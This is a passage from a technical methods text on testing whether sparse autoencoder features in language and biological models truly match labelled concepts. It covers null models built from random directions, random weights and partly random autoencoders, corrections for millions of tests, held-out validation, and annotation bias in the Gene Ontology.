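The test averages over whole answers, so it doesn't treat tokens as independent, but it does treat up to 100 answers to the same prompt as independent. For example, a feature might fire only on answers to a prompt about tomato soup. Shuffling individual answers spreads these across all the groups, so the feature's differences stay small. Shuffling whole prompts would put them all in one group, and the feature could then produce a sizeable difference by chance. The null distribution would therefore be wider. The observed difference is 22 times the shuffled average, so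 the result would probably still hold.

The test shows only that at least one feature is more active in philosophical answers than in practical ones. That feature could be responding to the first person, abstract nouns or the absence of numbered steps rather than to philosophy. The feature with the largest difference came 15th in the study's main ranking, and the study went on to examine a different feature most closely.

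### Random directions

Token set enrichment has no samples to shuffle, so a researcher can instead draw thousands of random directions, rank the vocabulary by each, and compute the same concept set's enrichment score for each ranking. The p-value is the share of random directions whose score is at least as high as the feature's. Fulcher's group used the same fix for gene enrichment, with random brain maps instead of random directions and genes instead of tokens.

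The alternative, drawing random tokens to stand in for the concept set, fails for the same reason as before. The score of token $t$ is $u_t \cdot d$, where $u_t$ is the token's output vector and $d$ the direction. If $d$ is equally likely to point any way, the correlation between the scores of two tokens is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

$$\operatorname{corr}(u_s \cdot d,\; u_t \cdot d) = \frac{u_s \cdot u_t}{\|u_s\|\,\|u_t\|}$$

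Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar output vectors, so a random direction that promotes "April" will tend to promote "June". If the 40 month tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, after subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary, the variance inflation factor is $1 + 39 \times 0.3 = 12.7$. A researcher who compared the months' average score with that of random tokens would then accept about a third of all random directions as month features at the 5% significance level. This error is most likely for concepts whose words are closely related, which are the concepts people most want to find.

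Random directions can also serve as a control when a researcher changes a model's activations. In one experiment, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the directions of three features from Qwen's activations while it answered. In 7 of 72 answers, meaningless placeholders replaced the content, as in a recipe without ingredients. The researchers then used 50 random directions, scaled to change the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount. Only 6 of 2,400 answers had such placeholders. But a standard check for garbled text flagged 8.5% of the answers produced with random directions, compared with 4.2% for the three features. Without a control of matching size, they could have attributed any damage to the features' meaning.

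### Partly random autoencoders

Comparing a feature with one random direction at a time leaves out an advantage of SAEs, which is that they have so many features. In a dictionary of 70,000, the best match for a concept may look impressive even if training contributed nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They tested three versions:

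- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when each feature should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, the vectors that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

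The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2, with 73,728 features per SAE. The group reports that the partly random versions match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is the accuracy of the sorting test described earlier, which uses a feature's description to separate 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 that don't. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

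The partly random scores in this summary come from more than one version. The averages below are for one common type of SAE, taken over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No partly random version does well on every measure, and choosing the best one for each measure makes the baselines look better than they are. Saying that these versions "match" fully trained SAEs is also too strong. Across 30 comparisons, covering two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for variance explained. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence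 that the versions are equal. Some of the editing comparisons could hardly have shown a difference, because the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in the deeper layer of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since the measure averages success on the target fact with preservation of the others.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach 0.6 with a learned direction, almost 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer. But learning doesn't account for the whole score. Raising the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, reduced the probing score slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

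The right baseline for an enrichment test depends on where the top items come from. If they are the texts that activate a feature, the relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, because in the other two versions training can change when each feature fires. The frozen encoder also has the least interpretable features, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. If the top items are the tokens that a feature promotes, the frozen decoder is the better comparison, because its directions are random and its enrichment can come only from related tokens having similar vectors.

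The probing and editing tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs. *SAEBench* reports a probing score of 0.65 for the model's own neurons in the same layer of Gemma 2, and significantly higher scores for every SAE trained in the study. On this test, the features of the soft-frozen decoder (0.66) and the frozen encoder (0.64) detect concepts about as well as ordinary neurons do. A gap of a few hundredths between a trained and a partly random SAE is therefore a substantial part of what SAEs gain over neurons.

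Karvonen and colleagues also scored SAEs at several stages of training, including before the first step. On many measures, the SAEs made most of their gains within the first 50 million of 500 million tokens. Similarly, one of the SAEs trained by Korznikov's group explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, against 86% at the end, although most of its directions had moved little. A researcher who used an SAE from early in training as the "untrained" baseline would therefore be comparing two largely trained SAEs.

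Other measures in the same benchmark, which also rely on labelled concepts, separate SAEs more clearly than probing does. One takes a classifier meant to predict people's professions from their biographies, but which has also learned to use their gender, and measures how much it improves when researchers set a few gender-related features to zero. On this measure and another that looks for gaps in what a feature covers, the best type of SAE beat the others by 30% to 40%. Korznikov's group didn't run their baselines on these two measures, so the close scores on probing and editing may not extend to them.

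None of these tests can show whether an SAE has found the directions that a model uses, because nobody knows what those directions are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these recovered 3 out of 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a success. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of activations for every input, recovered 99.9%.

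When some directions were far more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Unlike concepts in text, the artificial directions occur independently of each other. TopK's advantage also didn't appear in Gemma 2, where its partly random versions were again competitive. But if SAEs trained on real models also miss most of the rarer directions, many rare concepts in a catalogue will have no feature of their own. Finding no enriched feature for such a concept would then be poor evidence that the language model doesn't represent it.

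### Models with random weights

The last null model replaces the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four other versions of the same models:

- the model's original weights, before any training;
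- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained vectors that represent input tokens;
- a control, which is the trained model except that every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that "April" never enters the model as the same vector twice.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in further excerpts activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. They repeated part of the experiment with ten times as much training data for the SAEs and got similar results.

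The overlap isn't universal. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than in the largest. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken's group found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess and language models give different results because of their data. Many ideas in language are rare and go with particular words, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

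The control shows that the scores depend on a given token always entering the model as the same vector. The random versions meet this condition, although they have learned nothing except, in one case, the token vectors. The control does not, and its features are nearly impossible to describe even though it has all the weights of a trained model. Features in the random versions often respond to particular tokens. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature fires on "trainers" and another on "papers". With random weights, one fires on "Stark", whether the text is about the city of Starkville or the film character Tony Stark.

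A short calculation explains how such features survive a random layer. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find them along the new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap's group found that a random two-layer network can make its inputs sparser, even when those inputs are pure noise. They did not settle whether random language models mainly preserve the structure of the text or add structure of their own.

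A feature of a random network can therefore be truly enriched. If it fires only on "April", all its active positions are month names. The enrichment will remain significant with a matched reference set and with shuffling by document, because the association is real: the network's activations preserve information about which token it received. But the enrichment isn't evidence that the network learned anything about months. Something similar could happen in a single-cell model with random weights, since genes with a shared function are often active in the same cells, and that pattern is already in the input data.

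Random and trained models differ more in how many different tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activation spreads over tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, but it was generally lower in random ones and didn't increase in this way. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random versions, descriptions tended to be worse for features that responded to more tokens.

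This suggests which concepts to test against a random model. A concept set that consists of one word and its spellings will probably have enriched features in both the trained and the random model. A set of twelve different months is a better choice, since random token vectors give "April" and "October" no special similarity. A random model that keeps the trained token vectors is a harder baseline, because related words may already have similar vectors before the first layer. A concept that the token alone can't decide, such as "May" the month rather than the surname, is a harder test still. For each concept, the researcher can run the same enrichment test on SAEs from both models, with the same texts and thresholds, and report how many features pass in each. If 40 features pass for month names in the trained model and 35 in the random one, the learned part of the result is closer to 5 features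 than to 40.

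## Correcting for millions of feature and concept pairs

Each p-value so far came from testing one feature against one concept. A researcher who wants to name all the features in an SAE tests every feature against every concept in the catalogue. With 30,000 features and 1,000 concepts, that makes 30 million tests. If no feature were related to any concept, up to 5% of the tests, or 1.5 million, would still give a p-value below 0.05.

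Short lists produce fewer false positives than the 5% limit allows, because overlap is counted in whole tokens. A random list of 20 tokens has a 1.6% chance of containing a month name, so only 1.6% of unrelated lists pass the limit for months. At that rate, 30 million tests would still produce 480,000 false positives.

Even when some associations are real, false ones can outnumber them. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, imagines an experiment that changes how often people mention 100 out of 10,000 concepts. Testing each concept at the 5% level would produce about 495 false findings, so even if it also found all 100 real changes, about 83% of the findings would be false.

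### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 30 million tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

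In the month example, three of a feature's top 20 tokens were month names. The p-value was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 300 times too large to pass the corrected threshold. Four month names would still fail, but only narrowly, with a p-value of $1.68 \times 10^{-9}$. Five would pass easily, at $4 \times 10^{-12}$.

Someone who names thousands of features can usually live with a few wrong names, as long as they are a small share of the total. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the false discovery rate:

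$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the number of significant results and $V$ the number of those that are false. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control*, set out the steps for $M$ tests and a target rate $\alpha$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(M)}$.
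2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/M$.
3. Declare the $k$ smallest p-values significant.

At a cut-off $t$, at most about $Mt$ unrelated pairs pass by chance. If $R$ pairs pass in total, the estimated share of false positives among them is $Mt/R$, and the procedure takes the largest cut-off that keeps this share within $\alpha$. For the month feature's p-value, $Mt$ is 15. If 300 pairs have p-values at least as small, the estimated share is 5% and the month result is significant. If only 100 pairs do, the share is 15% and the result is not significant, unless a looser cut-off meets the condition, as it would with 600 pairs at or below $10^{-6}$.

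So whether the month feature passes the test depends partly on the other features. In an SAE with thousands of single-word features, their very strong associations loosen the limit for every other pair. Suppose the procedure returns 9,500 results that link features to single words, all real, and 500 that link features to abstract ideas, all false. The false share is 5%, as intended, but anyone who studies only the abstract features will be studying noise. Correcting for the two kinds of concept separately would avoid this.

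If the tests are independent, the procedure is slightly stricter than its target. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* gives the actual rate as $\alpha$ times the share of tests with no real effect, and mentions methods that relax the limit by estimating this share. These methods would make little difference here because nearly all of the 30 million pairs are unrelated.

### Tests that depend on one another

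The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also holds for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value for one unrelated pair must not make high p-values for the other pairs less likely. Overlap tests on the same list can violate this condition. In a list of 20 tokens, each month name leaves one fewer place for a verb, so a small p-value for months tends to go with a slightly larger one for verbs. The effect is small for rare concepts, but the proof doesn't cover it.

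The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence. It follows the same steps with a stricter target:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} 1/i}$$

For 30 million tests the sum is about 17.8, so a target of 5% becomes 0.28%. To pass, the month result would then need about 5,300 pairs at least as extreme, instead of 300. Lee and colleagues consider the procedure too conservative in most cases.

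Dependence can cause trouble even if the guarantee holds, because the false discovery rate is an average. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 10,000 correlated measurements and no real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% found nothing in more than 95% of them, but in the rest it sometimes declared up to 20% of all measurements significant. They saw the same pattern in real data with shuffled labels. In data on about 65 metabolites, around 96% of the shuffles produced no findings, but in a few, as many as 85% of the metabolites were declared significant.

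SAE features are correlated too. If plural nouns happen to be common in the medical articles of a text sample, a hundred plural-noun features could all look enriched for medicine because of that one coincidence. A researcher can find out how often this happens by shuffling whole documents, repeating the analysis, and recording the number of significant pairs each time.

Benjamini–Yekutieli had fewer and milder bursts of this kind in Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, but missed more real effects. They cite an earlier benchmark in which its detection rate was 30% lower than Benjamini–Hochberg's.

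Carlson instead estimates the dependence from the data. The method multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all features in that text to preserve the correlations between them. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest test statistics get by chance. The researcher can also tolerate a few errors, for example by limiting the chance of five or more false results to 5%.

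Carlson applied this to a survey experiment in which some participants read an expert's explanation of US inflation, which blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. Carlson used the 758 resulting texts to test whether reading the expert's explanation changed how often each of 5,420 features fired.

| Correction | Significant features |
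|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 |
| Resampling, no errors tolerated | 106 |
| Resampling, up to four errors tolerated | 162 |

Accounting for dependence added only nine features, while tolerating errors added 56. In a second experiment, with 673 texts, the count rose from 3 to 17. One of the original three was a feature for "a" or "an" before the word "result". If at most four of the 17 are false, at least 13 are real. The guarantee holds only if the sample is large and few errors are tolerated. Carlson suggests checking the guarantee by randomly assigning people to imaginary treatment groups, so that any significant result must be false.

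### Which tests belong together

Each of these corrections requires choosing which tests to count, a group statisticians call a family. Whether the month feature remains significant after correction depends on that choice.

| Question | Tests | Bonferroni limit | p-value of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts match this one feature, chosen in advance? | 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Passes |
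| Which features match month names? | 30,000 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | Passes |
| Which features match which concepts? | 30 million | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | Fails |

Correcting within each feature suits questions about a single feature, but it can mislead a researcher who then makes a claim about the whole SAE. With Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% inside each feature, a feature unrelated to every concept has up to a 5% chance of getting at least one label. If no feature matched any concept, about 1,500 of the 30,000 features could still get one. If 3,000 features really matched a concept and the test found them all, another 1,350 could get labels by chance. Nearly a third of the labelled features would then have only false labels, even though the researcher set the rate at 5%.

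Genomics software makes it easy to overlook the need to correct across lists. The program by Wu and colleagues corrects separately within each gene list by default, even for 100 lists and 141,002 gene sets. That is reasonable for a biologist who has two or three lists and a separate question about each, but with 100 unrelated lists, about five could return a significant result by chance.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* counts a feature as annotated if at least one term from five biological databases is significant, using Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. Its methods section doesn't specify which tests were corrected together. Correcting within each feature over all five databases together would allow up to 5% of features to be annotated by chance. Correcting each database separately would allow up to 23% if the databases were independent,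 but they overlap, so the real figure would be lower. The study reports annotations for 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's. Chance alone can't explain either figure, but it could account for a good part of scGPT's if each database was corrected separately.

A two-stage correction suits the question of how many features have a label. Kanduri and colleagues describe a version used in studies that link genetic variants to gene activity, where researchers correct first within a region of the genome and then across regions. For an SAE, the first stage would give each feature a single p-value for whether it matches any concept. The simplest way is to multiply the feature's smallest p-value by the number of concepts, which turns the month feature's $5 \times 10^{-7}$ into $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The second stage applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the 30,000 feature-level p-values. The month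 feature again passes only if there are about 300 results at least as extreme, but these must now come from 300 different features, whereas a correction over pairs would count one feature that matches 40 nested concepts 40 times.

The share of labelled features also depends on the size of the catalogue. Adding concepts gives each feature more chances of a real match, but it also lowers the p-value limit. If the catalogue grows from 1,000 to 10,000 concepts, the Bonferroni limit inside a feature falls from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so a match with a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ no longer counts as significant. In the single-cell study, the KEGG database yielded 34,486 significant pairs across Geneformer's 82,525 features, so it could have annotated at most 42% of them, compared with 52% for all five databases. A higher share of labelled features in one model than in another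 means little unless both studies used the same catalogue and the same family of tests.

Researchers can also legitimately reduce the number of tests by removing features for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Carlson drops features that never fire in the sample. Dropping features because they look unpromising for the concept under test would bias the result.

### Testing a label on the examples that suggested it

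Correction works only if the researcher knows how many labels were considered. With a fixed catalogue, the number is 1,000 per feature. When a person or language model reads the top texts and writes a label, they implicitly choose from an unknown number of candidates, so the researcher doesn't know what to divide the significance threshold by. That label is also nearly certain to pass a test on the same texts.

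Choosing the best of many labels also exaggerates that label's effect size. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens and is unrelated to all of 1,000 concepts, each of which covers 1% of the text. A typical concept will cover 10 of those tokens, but the best one will cover about 21 by luck, a fold enrichment of 2.1. In fresh text, that same concept will cover only about 10 of every 1,000 tokens on which the feature fires.

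The remedy is to choose each feature's label on one part of the data and test it on another. Each feature then has only one label to test, which reduces the number of tests from 30 million to 30,000. The researcher should divide the data by document, because two halves of one article are not independent evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trains the SAE on 60% of the text, labels features on 20% and tests the effect of removing them on the remaining 20%. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others.

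Splitting is harder for lists of promoted tokens, because a feature's direction gives the same ranking however much text the researcher collects. The researcher can split the vocabulary at random instead, but this considerably reduces statistical power. If the top 10 tokens in the test half included two of the three month names, their p-value would be about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. This exceeds the limit of $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, even though the split cut the number of tests a thousandfold.

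### Twenty hypotheses about headlines

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of split in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* to find out what makes people click on a headline. They trained a small SAE, with about a thousand features, on numerical summaries of headlines from the website Upworthy. They then fitted a regression that predicts clicks from feature activations, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained.

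A language model compared ten texts that strongly activated a feature with ten that weakly activated it, and proposed a description. It did this three times, and the group kept the description with the best F1 on 200 further examples. Up to this point, all the data came from the training and validation sets.

A second language model read about 4,400 held-out headlines and recorded which of the 20 descriptions applied to each. The group put all 20 into one regression and used the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests, $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. They didn't need to correct for the thousand features they had searched, because the search hadn't used the held-out data.

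Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses were significant. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock attracted more clicks, and those that ask the reader a question attracted fewer. The group also tested 20 hypotheses on the star ratings of Yelp reviews and 20 on the party of speakers in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 0.15. Three other methods produced 20, 23 and 24 significant hypotheses. The remaining 15 hypotheses may still be true, because a description that largely repeats another can lose its significance when both are in the same regression.

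Most of the associations with clicks are weak. Each significant hypothesis, used alone to predict which headlines got more clicks, had an area under the curve between 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The test concerns the description and not the feature, which is an advantage for anyone who plans to use the description. Movva and colleagues prove that if a feature predicts the outcome, an accurate description of it must do so too. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. With $Z$ for the feature firing and $\hat{Z}$ for the description applying,

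$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.84. At that value, precision or recall must be 0.84 or lower, so the right-hand side is at least 0.16. Only one of the significant differences for headlines exceeded 0.16, so the theorem alone couldn't guarantee that a description keeps its feature's predictive power, and the held-out test was needed to establish it.

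### Competing against knockoff copies

A researcher can compare each feature with a synthetic copy instead of computing a p-value for it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies this method, called model-X knockoffs, to features that predict whether a film review is positive.

A knockoff copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the review labels. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. Enkhbayar fits one regression to the originals and copies together, with a penalty that favours small coefficients, and computes for each feature

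$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the original and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of the copy. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are equally likely to win, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Let $H(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $L(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. $L(t)$ then estimates how many of the $H(t)$ high scorers are useless. For a target false discovery rate $q$, the method finds the smallest $t$ that satisfies

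$$1 + L(t) \le q\,H(t)$$

and selects every feature that scores at least that much.

Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 features. The method needs more sentences than features, so the study kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored lower than their copies by an equally large margin.

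The approach improves on testing features one at a time because it accounts for correlations between features, so a feature that merely accompanies a useful one shouldn't be selected. But the study's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusions.

The introduction claims control of the false discovery rate whatever the distribution of the features. The abstract qualifies this by mentioning that the copies come from a Gaussian model, which assumes bell-shaped activations. SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. One of the selected features fires on only 5.2% of the sentences, while its copy would have a nonzero, often negative, value on practically every sentence. The two are easy to distinguish, so the swapping condition fails and the exact guarantee doesn't apply. The actual false discovery rate may still be close to 10%. A simulation could test this by using invented labels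 that depend on a few known features and counting how many other features the method selects.

Even an exact guarantee wouldn't support the study's suggested wording, that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The 10% limit applies to the average share of false discoveries over repetitions of the whole procedure, and the share in any one run can be higher.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the unselected 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. They could equally be features for Arabic script or past-tense verbs, which have nothing to do with a reviewer's opinion. Some may predict sentiment but duplicate what other features provide. Others may have gone unselected because strong correlations between features force the copies to be very similar to the originals, which makes the result of each comparison close to random. The 25% figure also doesn't apply to the whole SAE, since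 the study never tested the 32,256 less active features.

The selected features may not represent sentiment either. The highest-scoring feature fires on 74% of the sentences, and Enkhbayar interprets it as encoding a broad sentiment pattern. It might instead respond to sentence length or to a common grammatical construction that is more frequent in favourable reviews. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy doesn't rule this out, and it was measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what a feature represents or show that it has a causal role.

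### Errors that correction leaves in place

Every correction assumes that the p-values, or the synthetic copies, are valid. If the null model ignores correlations, the p-values are already too small before correction. In Fulcher and colleagues' study, random brain maps still produced falsely significant categories after correction for multiple tests.

Even after a Bonferroni correction, the wrong reference set can produce a false positive. For the feature that fires on the openings of news articles, the overlap with month names has a p-value of about $10^{-33}$ when tested against the whole text sample, which would remain significant after correcting for any realistic number of tests. Against the matched reference set, the p-value is 0.18.

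A wrong label can pass Bonferroni correction even when the null model and reference set are right. If the feature for women's first names had "April", "May" and "June" in its top 20 tokens, each with and without an initial space, its enrichment for months would be significant after correction for 30 million tests. "Months" would still be the wrong label, although the association would be real.

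## The concept catalogue: gaps, bias, nesting and split features

An enrichment test can only return concepts that are in its catalogue, so the catalogue's gaps and biases carry over to the labels. For example, if a catalogue has a set of month names but no set of women's first names, no test can correctly label a feature that promotes "April", "May", "June", "Alice" and "Grace". Biologists have used the Gene Ontology so long and so widely that they have measured many of these problems in it.

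### Much-studied genes

Some genes have far more annotations than others. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) report in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* that in January 2015, 16% of human protein-coding genes had more than ten annotations each and together held 58% of the total. About a third of genes had none. These figures exclude annotations assigned by software and those that only give a location in the cell.

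This can produce false enrichment. Suppose 3,200 of the 20,000 genes in the reference set (16%) are well annotated, and a typical 200-gene term has 116 of its genes (58%) in that group. Now draw 20 genes at random from the well-annotated group. Under the ordinary overlap test, the expected number of matches with the term is 0.2, and three or more matches have a p-value of 0.001. But the expected number for this list is actually 0.725, and it has three or more matches about 3.4% of the time. Across 1,000 such terms, about 34 would pass a threshold of 0.001 instead of one.

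A feature's top genes may well include a disproportionate share of well-annotated genes. In *Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes*, Pritykin, Ghersi and Singh (2015) compared human genes that take part in at least two distinct processes with other annotated genes. The multifunctional genes were active in more tissues, and their proteins were 16% longer on average. A gene active in more tissues has more chances to activate a feature in a single-cell model, and a longer protein has more positions where a feature could activate.

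The inequality has grown. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. It rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew almost sixfold. Both figures exclude genes with no annotations, so the inequality among all genes is larger. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, weight specific terms more heavily than general ones and still find that inequality stayed high from 2013 to 2022.

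Haynes and colleagues blame a feedback loop that includes enrichment analysis. Researchers run a gene list through the ontology, choose genes from the significant terms for further experiments, and so add annotations to genes that already had some. In line with this, the number of publications linking a gene to a disease correlated weakly with the gene's number of annotations (0.11) and not at all with the evidence from gene activity in over 41,000 patients (−0.003). Biology is also part of the explanation. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that understudied genes tend to be less active, more specific to one tissue and evolutionarily younger, all of which makes them harder to study.

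### One ranking for every function

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, asked how well someone could predict a gene's functions from its number of annotations alone. They scored each gene $g$ by

$$M(g) = \sum_{i:\, g \in S_i} \frac{1}{K_i\,(N-K_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is a Gene Ontology set that contains the gene, $K_i$ is the size of that set and $N$ is the number of genes. This is a count of the gene's terms in which membership of a small set counts for more. They ranked all genes by this score and used the same ranking as the prediction for every function. For sets of 20 to 1,000 genes, the average area under the curve was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

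Gillis and Pavlidis point out that this result is circular, because they built the ranking from the annotations it predicts. They therefore tested the ranking on lists of candidate disease genes from other databases. For comparison, they ran GeneMANIA, a program that uses protein interactions to predict whether a gene belongs to a group.

| Disease | Annotation ranking | GeneMANIA |
|---|---|---|
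| Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so it contains no information about which disease is in question. It averaged 0.76 across 4,069 diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. Possible explanations are that genes involved in disease are studied more and so gather more annotations, that well-known genes are more likely to become candidates, and that some genes really do matter in many diseases.

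The same bias can go unnoticed in other data. In a network of protein interactions, GeneMANIA predicted Gene Ontology sets with an average area of 0.70. Ranking genes only by their number of interaction partners gave 0.63. Gillis and Pavlidis then generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of partners, and used them as a null model for two sets. One set had an area of 0.67 and a p-value below 0.001. The other had a larger area, 0.78, but also a larger p-value, about 0.035, because its genes had so many partners that random networks often did nearly as well.

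An enrichment test on features can use the same idea by matching the reference set on the number of annotations. In the example of 20 well-annotated genes, this gives the correct expectation of 0.725. However, Simillion and colleagues object to a method that gives less weight to genes in many sets, because those genes are likely to be key regulators. A feature that responds to such regulators would lose part of its real enrichment from this correction.

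### Results that change with the catalogue

A feature's label can change even if the model, the SAE and the data stay the same. Tomczak and colleagues took gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases and ran the same overlap test on each with yearly versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. They compared the significant terms with those from March 2015 using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms in both results divided by the number in either. The median index was 0.27 with the 2004 ontology and recent annotations. With a recent ontology and old annotations, it was at most 0.1 for every year until 2010.

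Influenza is an example. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the virus by producing interferon-gamma, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" ought to be significant for a list of 967 influenza genes. But the term didn't exist until 2008, and up to 2011 it had only 15 genes, two of which were on the list. In 2012 it had 87 genes, and from then on it was significant. An analyst in 2010 could have concluded that the data showed no interferon response.

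The Jaccard index is strict, though. If a new version replaces a term with a close relative, the index counts a disagreement even though a biologist would see the same result. Pitarch and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation that counted similar terms as matches and found the results surprisingly stable. The version still affects counts, such as the share of an SAE's features with at least one significant term.

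### Agreement built into the annotations

In January 2015, 57% of human gene annotations came from software without a curator's judgement, according to Tomczak and colleagues. The software often gives a protein the same term as a protein of known function that has a very similar sequence. A protein language model also learns from sequences, so its features may agree with the catalogue for a reason that has little to do with function.

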